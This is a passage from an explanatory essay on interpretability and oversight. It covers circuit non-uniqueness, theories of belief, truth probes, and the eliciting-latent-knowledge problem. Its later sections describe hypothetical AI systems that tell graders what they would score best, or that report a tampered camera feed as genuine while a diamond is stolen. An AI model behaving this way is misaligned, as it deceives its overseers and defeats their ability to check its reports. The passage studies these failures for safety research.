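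Chalmers then showed that this requirement is still too weak for automata without inputs. Any object meets it if it contains a clock, which steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays where someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a new series of clock states, which can stand for another of the automaton's possible runs. He therefore moved to automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to a part of the system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, in which every open system goes through the same sequence of states as the program over a limited time. An overseer can accept this, because a match with one past run doesn't help predict what the system will do with the next input.

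The interchange test is nearly an experimental version of Chalmers's requirement, since it divides the system into parts and creates situations that would not otherwise arise. This is why Geiger and colleagues regard the 2025 theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. Whether the theorem defeats Chalmers depends on what counts as a part. If B1 must have neurons of its own, the theorem no longer applies, but that requirement also rules out the rotated explanation of the pairs network, an explanation most researchers would want to keep.

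### Tests on pre-trained language models

Rival explanations also turn up with the field's ordinary tools, not only in extreme cases like the rock and the unrestricted mappings. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, for circuits that complete the same kind of two-name sentence. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each scored 100% when run alone. Twenty circuits from repeated searches used 7,382 connections in total, and only 11 of these were in all twenty. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the way such models add up many small contributions, with so many possible subsets that very different ones come to nearly the same total.

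Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied small groups of neurons in intact models. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the model has to identify Simba to reach it. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, in this case who the main character is. The model then often ranked "Simba" above "Scar". Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test every one to see which smaller groups were enough to cause this change.

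| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons change the preferred answer | Of these, questions where two groups with no neuron in common each suffice | Fewest neurons needed for the *Lion King* question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 7 |

Twelve random neurons never changed the preferred answer. Separate groups that each sufficed were common when the model only narrowly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 questions) and less common when its preference was strong (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. Part of the non-uniqueness may therefore come from the test, because many different small changes will flip an answer that the model only narrowly prefers.

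Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how easily a group of neurons can be mistaken for a mechanism. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the 12 activations with those from a question about another capital also made almost no difference, because the neurons had nearly the same values every time. The model depended on them for all such questions, and there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

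In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would report the same mechanism. The question matters legally because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale again used GPT-2 and the two-name task, and varied seven choices an analyst must make, such as how to disable a connection and how to score a circuit, using only options from published work. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the computation happens and how many components take part.

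Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73.2% of pairs of statements disagreed. The most common statement (41% of the total) placed the work in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) placed it in the late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits.

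This is weaker evidence than Chen's that no single mechanism exists, because unreliable methods can give conflicting results even when there is one. Mahale's smallest circuits got only about half of the examples right, no better than guessing between two names, so many of the conflicting statements came from poor explanations. But even circuits that were right about 95% of the time shared hardly more errors than chance would predict, so they were not one mechanism described in several ways. The study covers one old model and one task, and nobody knows whether the numbers would be better or worse for a leading model.

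### Which claims survive

The obvious response is to allow only rotations and similar linear mappings, in which case the proof that every algorithm fits every network fails. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show that linear mappings can still mislead. A neuron is added to a language model, with a value of +1 if the subject of a sentence is a woman and −1 if it is a man. It has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. The model also has a direction in its activations that controls whether the verb is singular (−0.5) or plural (+0.5). A linear mapping can define a new coordinate halfway between the two directions. Copying that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man moves the verb direction from −0.5 to +0.5, changing "is" to "are". The model therefore appears to use gender to choose the verb. The researchers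 also found such features in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

In the thought experiment, though, the weights do settle the matter. No path connects the neuron to the output, so the claim that the model uses it is false under any sensible mapping. Any other part without such a path can likewise be said to play no role, but such clear cases are rare in real models. Restricting mappings to linear ones usually leaves a more modest claim, that one can read and change a certain variable in a certain layer by linear means. The restriction may also exclude true explanations. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences in a layered, "onion"-like form that no linear mapping captures.

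Preferring simpler explanations rules out mappings that do the whole computation themselves, but it is little help in choosing between closely matched explanations. Both recipes for XOR, for example, need three gates, not counting negations. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy is worth. The simplest explanation may also be wrong. The network that learned clock arithmetic used waves, which few people would have called simpler than carrying digits. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of three connections that scored 86.7% alone, yet removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy above 99%. Simplicity would be better evidence if training favoured simple solutions, and Geiger and colleagues point to some findings that it does. Without that link to training, having the shortest accurate description anyone has found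 doesn't establish that the network works that way.

Perhaps an explanation only has to let us predict and control a network's behavior. Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. On this view, "overwriting these 12 neurons makes the model prefer Simba" is true even if overwriting many other groups of neurons would do the same. We give up the further claim that these 12 neurons are the mechanism, but an engineer who wants to change the model's answer doesn't need it.

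Not knowing which mechanism a network runs is a problem for overseers, because they want to know what a system will do in situations they haven't tried. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who solves the pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the child should also manage arrows, provided they can tell up from down. A mapping that fits only the tested inputs supports no such prediction. When two explanations predict different behaviour on a new input, the overseer can try that input and reject at least one of them. If the overseer can't create the situation, both explanations remain, and their equal success so far gives no reason to trust either one's prediction.

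The remaining response is to treat a claim about a mechanism as incomplete until someone states its vocabulary, meaning the mappings it allows between the network and the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues define running an algorithm relative to a class of allowed mappings, so two analysts who allow different mappings can reach different conclusions about the same network and both be right. "This network runs the pairs algorithm" is like "the shop is on the left", which is neither true nor false until we specify which way the speaker is facing. "Some rotation of the first hidden layer gives an interchange accuracy above 95% on these inputs" is complete, and the weights determine whether it is true.

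This response saves the most claims, but it lets a developer choose the vocabulary that gives the most reassuring answer. As a safeguard, Mahale proposes that analysts declare every defensible setting and report what share of them produce the same statement. The most lenient standard Mahale considered would require 80% of settings to produce the same statement, but the most common statement about GPT-2 reached 41%.

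For the code-writing model, the overseer would have to say what in the activations counts as following the variable, and which mappings are allowed. The claim might then be true on every reasonable choice. For example, changing the variable's stored value halfway through might always change which line the model reports, whichever mapping the analyst used to find that value. But if the claim is true on some reasonable choices and false on others, further measurements of the same network won't settle it, because the disagreement is about what the claim means.

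## Is there a fact about what a model knows or believes?

The claim that the code-writing model knows about a security hole has the same difficulty as a claim about its mechanism, since someone has to say which activations count as information about the hole. It also has a difficulty of its own, because people disagree about what a belief is.

### Three views of belief

*Representationalism* is the view that believing something means having an internal state that stands for it and plays the right part in reasoning and action. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) cites an estimate that most contemporary philosophers of mind probably hold some version of this view.

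Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett instead defended *interpretationism*, the view that a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. For Dennett, if we can predict a system well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", whatever its internal structure.

A third view treats talk of belief as a convenient way of speaking. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan accepts that a language model contains knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does. Someone who says Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda is using a figure of speech.

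The three views lead to different verdicts on the following case. Suppose the code-writing model always treats one login function as unsafe. It never passes outside input to the function, warns reviewers about it, and proposes a repair when asked. Engineers then look inside the model and find no common state behind this behavior. Training has produced thousands of separate rules, one for each kind of request, and changing one rule does not change the others.

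| View | Does the model believe that the function is unsafe? | What would change the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representationalism | No. Nothing in the model stands for this fact across its different uses. | A single state that turns out to drive all these responses |
| Interpretationism | Yes. No other interpretation predicts the model's behaviour as well. | Behaviour in new situations that fits another interpretation better |
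| Convenience | Not literally. "Believes" is a handy summary of what the model does. | For Shanahan, a capacity to tell truth from falsehood, beyond modelling which words follow which |

An engineer could describe every rule and every output to all three parties without changing anybody's mind, but their views lead them to look at different evidence. If the rules are separate, the model's caution so far gives little reason to expect caution on a request that no rule covers. An interpretationist can accept this, and would revise the interpretation if the model then used the function carelessly. The two views would conflict less often if everyone could see the model's behaviour in every possible situation, but overseers see only a small part of it.

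For some systems the views mostly agree. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents in a simulated town, each made up of a language model and a file of English sentences. A program writes an agent's observations and goals into the file and feeds the relevant ones back to the language model. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, then invited every resident and asked what activities they wanted. The sentence about the party is an internal state that drives this behaviour, and the behaviour would be hard to explain without it. But the language model may also contain information that isn't in the file, and an overseer would be worried about that information.

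Shanahan argues that a bare language model has no beliefs because it only predicts words. Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023) replies that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies, and a network that only has to predict text may do so partly by tracking which sentences are true. On this account, whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. The reply does not work against a broader version of the convenience view, which treats talk of belief as shorthand even when it is about people.

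### Chalmers's proposal

A propositional attitude is an attitude, such as belief or desire, towards a proposition, such as "it is hot outside". To avoid the argument about minds, Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a generalised version that does not require a mind. Under this version, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal.

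Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to know what it believes or wants, because "kill" and "humans" are both active in "kill humans" and in "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents a war may be predicting it or aiming at it. Chalmers therefore proposes *thought logging* as a task for the field: building a tool that lists a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then an 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, but a log of the active judgements might be feasible.

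The task has a precedent in philosophy. In 1974 David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl and have to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Nobody will ever know that much about a person, but engineers can know nearly all the computational facts about a network. They still need a theory that leads from those facts to attitudes. Most candidates combine two principles:

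- *Information*: a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions.
- *Use*: a state represents whatever it directs the system's further processing and behaviour towards.

In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, both principles led to the same answer. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, and a probe could detect from the activations whether there was a black tile on square e4. When the researchers changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. They could run this test because they knew the true state of the board. The truth is much harder to establish for most of what a general-purpose model might represent, and the method doesn't obviously extend from beliefs to goals.

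The weights may not settle what a model believes either. Many philosophers think that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, so two identical brains could think about different liquids if the lakes around them held different liquids. Chalmers suggests using content that depends only on what is inside the system, such as "the clear liquid around here". That would be enough for most of an overseer's purposes.

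### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose more specific conditions. Suppose that researchers have found a candidate representation of truth in a language model, together with a probe that reads it. The more fully it meets these four standards, the more reason there is to treat it as belief:

- *Accuracy.* The readings are mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Davidson and Lewis made a similar demand on anyone interpreting a stranger, because we can't make sense of a speaker whom we take to be wrong about nearly everything.
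- *Coherence.* The readings roughly obey logic and probability, and they stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. If the model counts "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also count "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true.
- *Uniformity.* One way of reading the representation works across subjects, from city locations to the sizes of numbers.
- *Use.* The model relies on the representation to decide what to write. Suppose that researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, that is evidence of use.

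Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity differently from the other three requirements. They call it pragmatic, because it makes the representation useful to the people who read it. They grant that a model that tracked truth piecemeal, with a different code for each subject, would still have beliefs in some sense. Weak evidence that models do this comes from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found in 2023 that the direction in activation space that separates true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative statements. A model may therefore score low on uniformity because current probes are limited, not because it lacks beliefs.

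### Why accuracy or consistency alone does not find belief

Early attempts to read beliefs from activations each relied on a single standard. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used accuracy. They trained probes on thousands of statements labeled true or false, and the probes performed impressively on a subject left out of the training. But the statements contained almost no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the work on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested it on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of six results were worse than chance. Adding the positive versions of the test sentences and hundreds of other negations to the training data did not help much.

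Better training data can reduce this failure but not eliminate it. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled. Among those, the true statements are almost exactly the ones scientists accept, and almost all of them are easy to verify online. An overseer needs the probe for open questions, where a statement can be true without being accepted by scientists or easy to verify online.

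Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". A probe gives the two sentences the numbers p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time, but it also rewards extreme numbers regardless of how sure the model is. The pair 0.6 and 0.4 gives a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 gives 0.0001. At best, then, the probe shows whether the model treats a sentence as true or false, not how sure it is. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy often above 80%, but only 62.1% on GPT-J, the only one of their models with the design that is now standard for chatbots.

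Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features, not just knowledge, satisfy this consistency condition. For example, a probe could give 1 to the plain sentence and 0 to its negation when the pair is about astronomy, and the reverse when it is about anything else. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the outputs don't depend on which sentence is true. Farquhar and colleagues also found experimental settings where such methods picked out whatever feature was most prominent in the activations. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes also reached a very low loss, but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, where 50% is the lowest score the method allows. Some had only learned which sentence in each pair contained the negation.

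Requiring consistency with all the laws of probability would rule out some properties that could be mistaken for what the model knows, but not "true and commonly believed", because the probabilities that a sentence has and lacks this property also add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues expect that future methods that don't use labels will still face a related problem, which is how to distinguish what a model knows from what a character it is playing would know.

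Researchers have kept looking for better probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) studies whether truth directions stay consistent under logical transformations and carry over to question answering, and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) seeks probes that generalise. Factual correctness differs from belief, since a model can believe something false. Work on detecting lies has met similar problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines two of them, role-play and spurious correlations.

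### When can we say that the model knew?

Philosophers usually take knowledge to require more than belief, but they disagree about what else it requires. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five definitions to language models. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". Many researchers would count the first answer as knowledge. It doesn't count under one of the five definitions, which requires the model to believe everything that follows logically from its beliefs and nothing that conflicts with them. No person meets that standard, since anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would also have to accept every theorem. A looser definition requires only beliefs that probably lead to correct predictions on relevant matters. In a survey of about a hundred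 people, Fierro and colleagues found that philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, decided not to wait for a definition. Their report imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Suppose that one series lets a thief replace the live picture with an old recording just before a guard walks in. The predictor correctly forecasts a picture without the guard. Asked whether the camera shows what is happening in the vault, the AI answers yes. Christiano and colleagues list seven features that together strongly suggest that an AI knew the better answer, in this case no:

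1. The question is clearly about something in the world, both here and in all the relevant training examples.
2. The two answers are very different, and not just two estimates within the margin of error.
3. The thing in question has observable effects that people roughly understand. A working camera shows whoever walks in.
4. The AI understands how people use the words. It would answer correctly where people could find out for themselves, if correct answers improved its training score.
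5. The thing matters for the AI's own task. The best forecast depends on whether the picture is live.
6. Some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks it, and the AI performs better because of this.
7. In this particular case, the same feature makes the AI's forecast fit the actual world much better than it would fit a world where "yes" was the right answer.

The first three are about the question, not the AI. The sixth combines Chalmers's two principles, information and use. The fifth and seventh show why the guard matters to the example. If nobody had walked in, the recording and the live picture might have looked the same, and the AI could have made its forecast without tracking the tampering. The case that it knew would then be much weaker.

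Christiano and colleagues do not claim that these features are necessary for knowledge, and they have no general way to test for them. The list is meant to identify clear cases, and people make the final judgement. A representationalist and an interpretationist would probably agree about such cases, because both the internal state and the pattern of behaviour are present. The list can support the claim that an AI knew about tampering, but it doesn't help with the model of separate rules, where the two views disagree.

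### Narrow elicitation and its border cases

Christiano and colleagues also limit their focus mainly to *narrow elicitation*, which means getting answers to questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was happening. They think this may be enough for safety, because if an AI's plans ever make it debatable whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. Three borderline cases show where this limit applies.

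An AI explains flu by viruses, but its overseers believe in miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues would not fault a method for either answer, because the overseers' concept is too poor to make the question unambiguous. These researchers' intuition is that the AI should say yes, since something real causes such clusters of illness and "miasma" is the overseers' word for it. If someone had poisoned the guests, the answer should be no, because the usual cause was absent. One could object that miasma doesn't exist, so "yes" is always false. This disagreement is about how to extend a mistaken word, and neither side has overlooked a fact about the party or the AI.

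Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, while people think in terms of lasting objects. If nobody has touched a chair, the AI should say that it is the same chair as a minute ago, even if nothing in its own representation corresponds to "same chair". If someone has swapped the chair for a perfect copy, that answer would be clearly wrong. If someone has replaced it one tiny piece at a time, people may disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but it would be wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

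If an AI makes a strawberry from scratch, it may be ambiguous whether the result counts as a strawberry, so narrow elicitation does not require a particular answer to that question. The overseer can instead ask where the object came from. Unlike an ordinary strawberry, it did not grow on a plant descended from plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

In the last two cases, we can clearly answer how things came to look this way even when we can't clearly answer "Is it really an X?" Fakes usually look right only because someone worked to make them so, and that work is part of their history. The method fails where people have no explanation that could be wrong. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when someone asks for a random number. People would have attributed his answer to chance anyway, so "chance" counts as the explanation under narrow elicitation. Narrow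 elicitation therefore misses subtle manipulation, which Christiano and colleagues hope to handle in another way.

A question can also seem unambiguous when it isn't. In a forum post, a reader of the report imagined a vault holding a lump of jade in 1763, when nobody yet knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If the AI's plan turns one into the other, the answer "Yes, the jade is still there" is true by the standards of 1763, but it leaves out a change that might matter a great deal to the owners. The reader suggested that a good system should at least add that its answer omits details its listeners cannot yet understand.

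### Why truth under some interpretation is cheap

The same reader's main argument is about the translation itself. Suppose developers train a translator to connect English words with the predictor's internal states, and it gives only answers that are true of those states under its own dictionary. The translator may still not be honest, because developers can check the dictionary only against a teacher's answers, and many dictionaries can make the same answers true.

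Logicians call truth under a given assignment of meanings *model-theoretic truth*. It is easy to achieve because any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some assignment, as Kurt Gödel proved in 1929. A translator could exploit this by predicting what the teacher would say, then building a dictionary that makes that answer true. If a thief has replaced the diamond with glass and the teacher would say "The diamond is there", the translator lets "diamond" stand for the predictor's state that represents the glass copy. The unrestricted mappings that fit any algorithm to any network worked in much the same way.

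Hilary Putnam argued against the idea that our words have a fixed relation to the world by showing that very different interpretations can make the same sentences true. In a 1981 example, he reinterpreted "cat" and "mat" to refer to cherries and trees without changing the truth value of any sentence. For the vault, let "diamond" stand for the predictor's egg states, and let "is in the vault" be true of the egg exactly when it used to be true of the diamond. If the dictionary adjusts every other word in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value.

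W. V. O. Quine had reached a related conclusion in 1960. He imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and if the linguist adjusts the translations of other words to match, either one fits everything the speakers would ever say. Quine concluded that no fact makes one translation correct, not even a fact about the speakers' brains. On his view, reading a network's weights would not settle what its words mean either.

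These famous examples are harmless to an overseer who wants to know whether the diamond is safe. An undetached rabbit part is present whenever a rabbit is, and the diamond-to-egg dictionary gives the same yes or no as the ordinary one in every situation, including those the teacher never saw. The dangerous dictionaries agree with the ordinary one on the teacher's answers but differ elsewhere, like the one that counts glass as diamond. So Quine and Putnam may be right that nothing fixes a unique meaning for the predictor's states, but there is still a fact about whether a translator gives wrong answers when someone steals the diamond.

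### Remedies

Collecting more answers from the teacher would rule out dictionaries that fit only by accident, and penalizing complexity would discourage contrived ones. Neither method works against a translator that has learned to predict the teacher, because it will also match the new answers, including the mistaken ones. Training may or may not produce such a translator.

A dictionary-building translator should work with almost any predictor, because it can use any sufficiently rich set of states, while a genuine translation should fit only one. Developers could therefore penalise translators that also work with other predictors. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample, a reporter that first tests whether the predictor works as expected. A dictionary-builder could run the same test and switch off when the predictor is unfamiliar, which would let it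 avoid the penalty.

Developers could also reward the translator for describing the vault correctly, whatever the predictor believes. The translator would then have to work out the facts about the vault, as a scientist would. This would be valuable if it succeeded, but it would not answer the question about internals, because a correct report about the vault misreports the predictor's belief whenever the predictor is mistaken.

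The more promising remedies make the translator depend on the predictor's structure. When philosophers proposed a similar constraint on language, that "cat" must have the right causal connection to cats, Putnam replied that this was just one more sentence to reinterpret. Lewis objected that the constraint is a condition an interpretation has to meet, not another sentence that has to come out true. Developers can enforce such a condition on the translator without stating it in the translator's language. For example, they could secretly change one of the predictor's states and check whether the translator's answers change accordingly. A translator built to give the answers the teacher expects would fail this check. But developers can run this check only if they already know what the changed state represents, as the Othello researchers did.

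The forum post proposes training the translator on the judgements of interpretability experts, starting with small parts of the network. The translator would at least have to use the network's structure, though it would also learn the experts' systematic errors. Those errors may be large, given how often Mahale's defensible analyses of one small model disagreed. The post adds that experts should follow each representation from when it first appears in training. An unlabelled diagram of the solar system could pass for a diagram of an atom, and only its history shows which it is. Similarly, a state that formed while the network was learning to recognise cats probably has something to do with cats. Following every state would take a great deal of work, and later training could change what a state does.

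None of these remedies helps when the predictor has no counterpart for the overseer's concept. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest answer as the value that the AI's own picture of the world makes most probable, given what it has observed. To make this well defined, they assume that the AI's picture contains the same variables as the real environment and that each question refers to exactly one of them. Under these assumptions, there is always a fact about what an honest answer would be, even if no overseer can find it out. They leave open what it would mean for an AI to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its picture.

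## Why does training on checkable questions leave the uncheckable ones open?

Even when a question has an honest answer, developers have to get the model to give it. They usually do this by rewarding correct answers, which requires someone to know which answers are correct. In 2020 Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the report about the diamond in the vault, introduced the term "inaccessible information" for what a model has learned but cannot be trained to report this way.

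His example is a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. Developers can compare each prediction with what she then says and train on the errors, but they have no such check for claims about what she is thinking. The model may well represent her thoughts in detail, because they help explain her words.

### Checking and transfer

Christiano defined accessible information as the smallest set that is closed under two mechanisms:

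- *Direct checking.* Overseers can check the information themselves, if necessary with the help of other accessible information.
- *Transfer.* The simplest model that provides some accessible information also provides this information.

The set of accessible facts starts with those that overseers can check unaided. It grows to include whatever they can check with the help of those facts, and whatever else the simplest model of those facts provides. This process repeats with the larger set until there is nothing new to add. Any fact still outside the set is inaccessible.

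What Alice would do if someone offered her a raise is accessible, at least roughly, because overseers could run a randomised experiment on people's reactions. Overseers can't check what she would do in conditions that nobody can create, so that could become accessible only by transfer from training on checkable questions. Transfer might happen if simulating the physics were the simplest way to predict tomorrow's events, for example, because the same simulation could run for a year. Christiano called this kind of transfer "dicey" and did not know whether long-term predictions are accessible. He thought transfer was unlikely for Alice's thoughts. Predicting her words may take nearly all the work needed to describe her thoughts, but the model would still lack the machinery that turns its internal representation into sentences people can understand.

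He expected the gap to matter because people care about inaccessible facts. A company that made every decision by testing its effect on easily measured numbers would let its code decay, lose its customers' goodwill and get into trouble with regulators. People who used only accessible quantities to steer powerful AI systems might similarly neglect important things.

### Three models with the same knowledge

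Perhaps developers could train a model to answer the uncheckable questions too, by demanding answers that are at least plausible and consistent. Christiano compared three models that this might produce:

- *M* reports only accessible facts, such as what Alice will say next.
- *M\** also puts M's representation of Alice's thoughts into words.
- *BAD* gives whichever answer the overseers would score best.

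The demand for plausible answers eliminates M, which has nothing credible to offer about Alice's feelings. It does not eliminate BAD. Let L(x, y) be the loss, the penalty for giving answer y to question x. Overseers have to compute L during training, so L is accessible even when the right answer isn't, and a model that is good at predicting accessible facts can predict L. BAD outputs the y with the lowest predicted loss. If its predictions are right, then for every question x

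L(x, BAD(x)) ≤ L(x, M\*(x)).

This holds for any loss that overseers can compute. If they hire stricter graders or add more checks, they get a new L, which BAD also minimises.

Suppose Alice claims to be content in her job but is secretly looking for another. The graders know only what she claims, so they assign a loss of 0.1 to "She is content" and 0.4 to "She is pretending". M\* gives the true answer and gets a loss of 0.4, while BAD says she is content and gets 0.1. If the graders found out about the job search, both models would give the true answer and get the same loss. Better grading can therefore bring M\*'s loss down to BAD's, but never below it.

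The argument assumes BAD predicts the loss well. A weak model would predict its graders' judgments poorly, so honest answers might score better. Checking many answers against each other also makes it harder to find the best-scoring set. Christiano expected both obstacles to stop helping by the time models reach roughly human level. BAD may also be the simpler model. It only has to replace "Is Alice happy?" with "Which answer would the graders like best?", a question M can already answer, whereas M\* needs new machinery.

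Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, asked in the comments why Christiano counted anything as accessible by transfer, since the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right could be one like BAD, which gives misleading answers to the rest. Christiano answered that he meant correct transfer. The model's answer has to be right, or at least be real evidence about the truth, a condition he admitted was hard to state formally. A model that puts Neptune's weight at 100 kg, for example, has not made that weight accessible. Hubinger replied that even correct transfer is little use to people who cannot distinguish it from incorrect transfer, unless they have an independent reason to expect the transfer to be correct, such as a strong guarantee of robustness.

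Hubinger's point seems right, and it is compatible with Christiano's definition, which concerns whether a trained model's answers are true, not whether overseers have grounds for believing them. A model could answer every question about Alice's thoughts correctly without giving anyone a feasible way to test its honesty.

### The SmartVault and its two reporters

Christiano and colleagues study the same problem in the vault from the previous section, which they call the SmartVault. The AI considers many sequences of actions. A model trained on human judgements rates the predictor's forecast for each one, and the AI carries out the sequence with the best rating. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so a sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake can get as high a rating as one that protects it.

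Developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases that people can judge confidently. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious.

To work out what this training could produce, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The person's net has a variable for where the diamond is. The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Two reporters could then emerge:

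- The *direct translator* searches the predictor's points for the diamond and converts its position into the person's terms, such as "in the vault" or "in a thief's bag".
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and computes what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
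| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thief gives up at the door | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief walks out with the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, crookedly, and takes the diamond | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond behind a flawless false picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly, and the reporters agree on all of them. A label is correct when the person's conclusion matches the facts, so if the predictor has the facts right, a reporter that gives the facts and one that gives the person's conclusion must give the same answer.

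Labelling mistakes make the problem worse because they can lead training to favour the human simulator. Suppose that developers label 1,000 cases and miss the tampering in 10 of them. The human simulator reproduces all 1,000 labels, including the wrong ones, so it makes no errors in training. The direct translator is right about the diamond every time, but training counts its 10 disagreements with the labels as errors. Labelling 100,000 cases at the same error rate would widen the gap to 1,000 errors. Random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, are less harmful because neither reporter can predict them, so 10 slips would add 10 errors to each reporter's total.

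If the developers find and remove the 10 mislabelled cases, both reporters make zero errors on the remaining 990. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume error-free labels and look for something that would break this tie in favour of the direct translator.

### Richer data

They search by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation must be possible but need not be likely, because they want a method that works however the predictor makes its predictions.

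The builder might first have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the results. Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer who thinks of 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all 100. This reporter matches every label the operator can supply, but it still fails when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

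AI assistants could teach the labellers such facts through debate, amplification or similar methods, though Christiano doubts that these methods are enough alone. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest. Even then, gradient descent, the repeated adjustment of weights that produced the predictor, may produce some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process that ends with people understanding it. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. With a similar amount of computation, the labellers would know less than the predictor, and a simulation of the best-taught labellers would have the same gaps in its knowledge.

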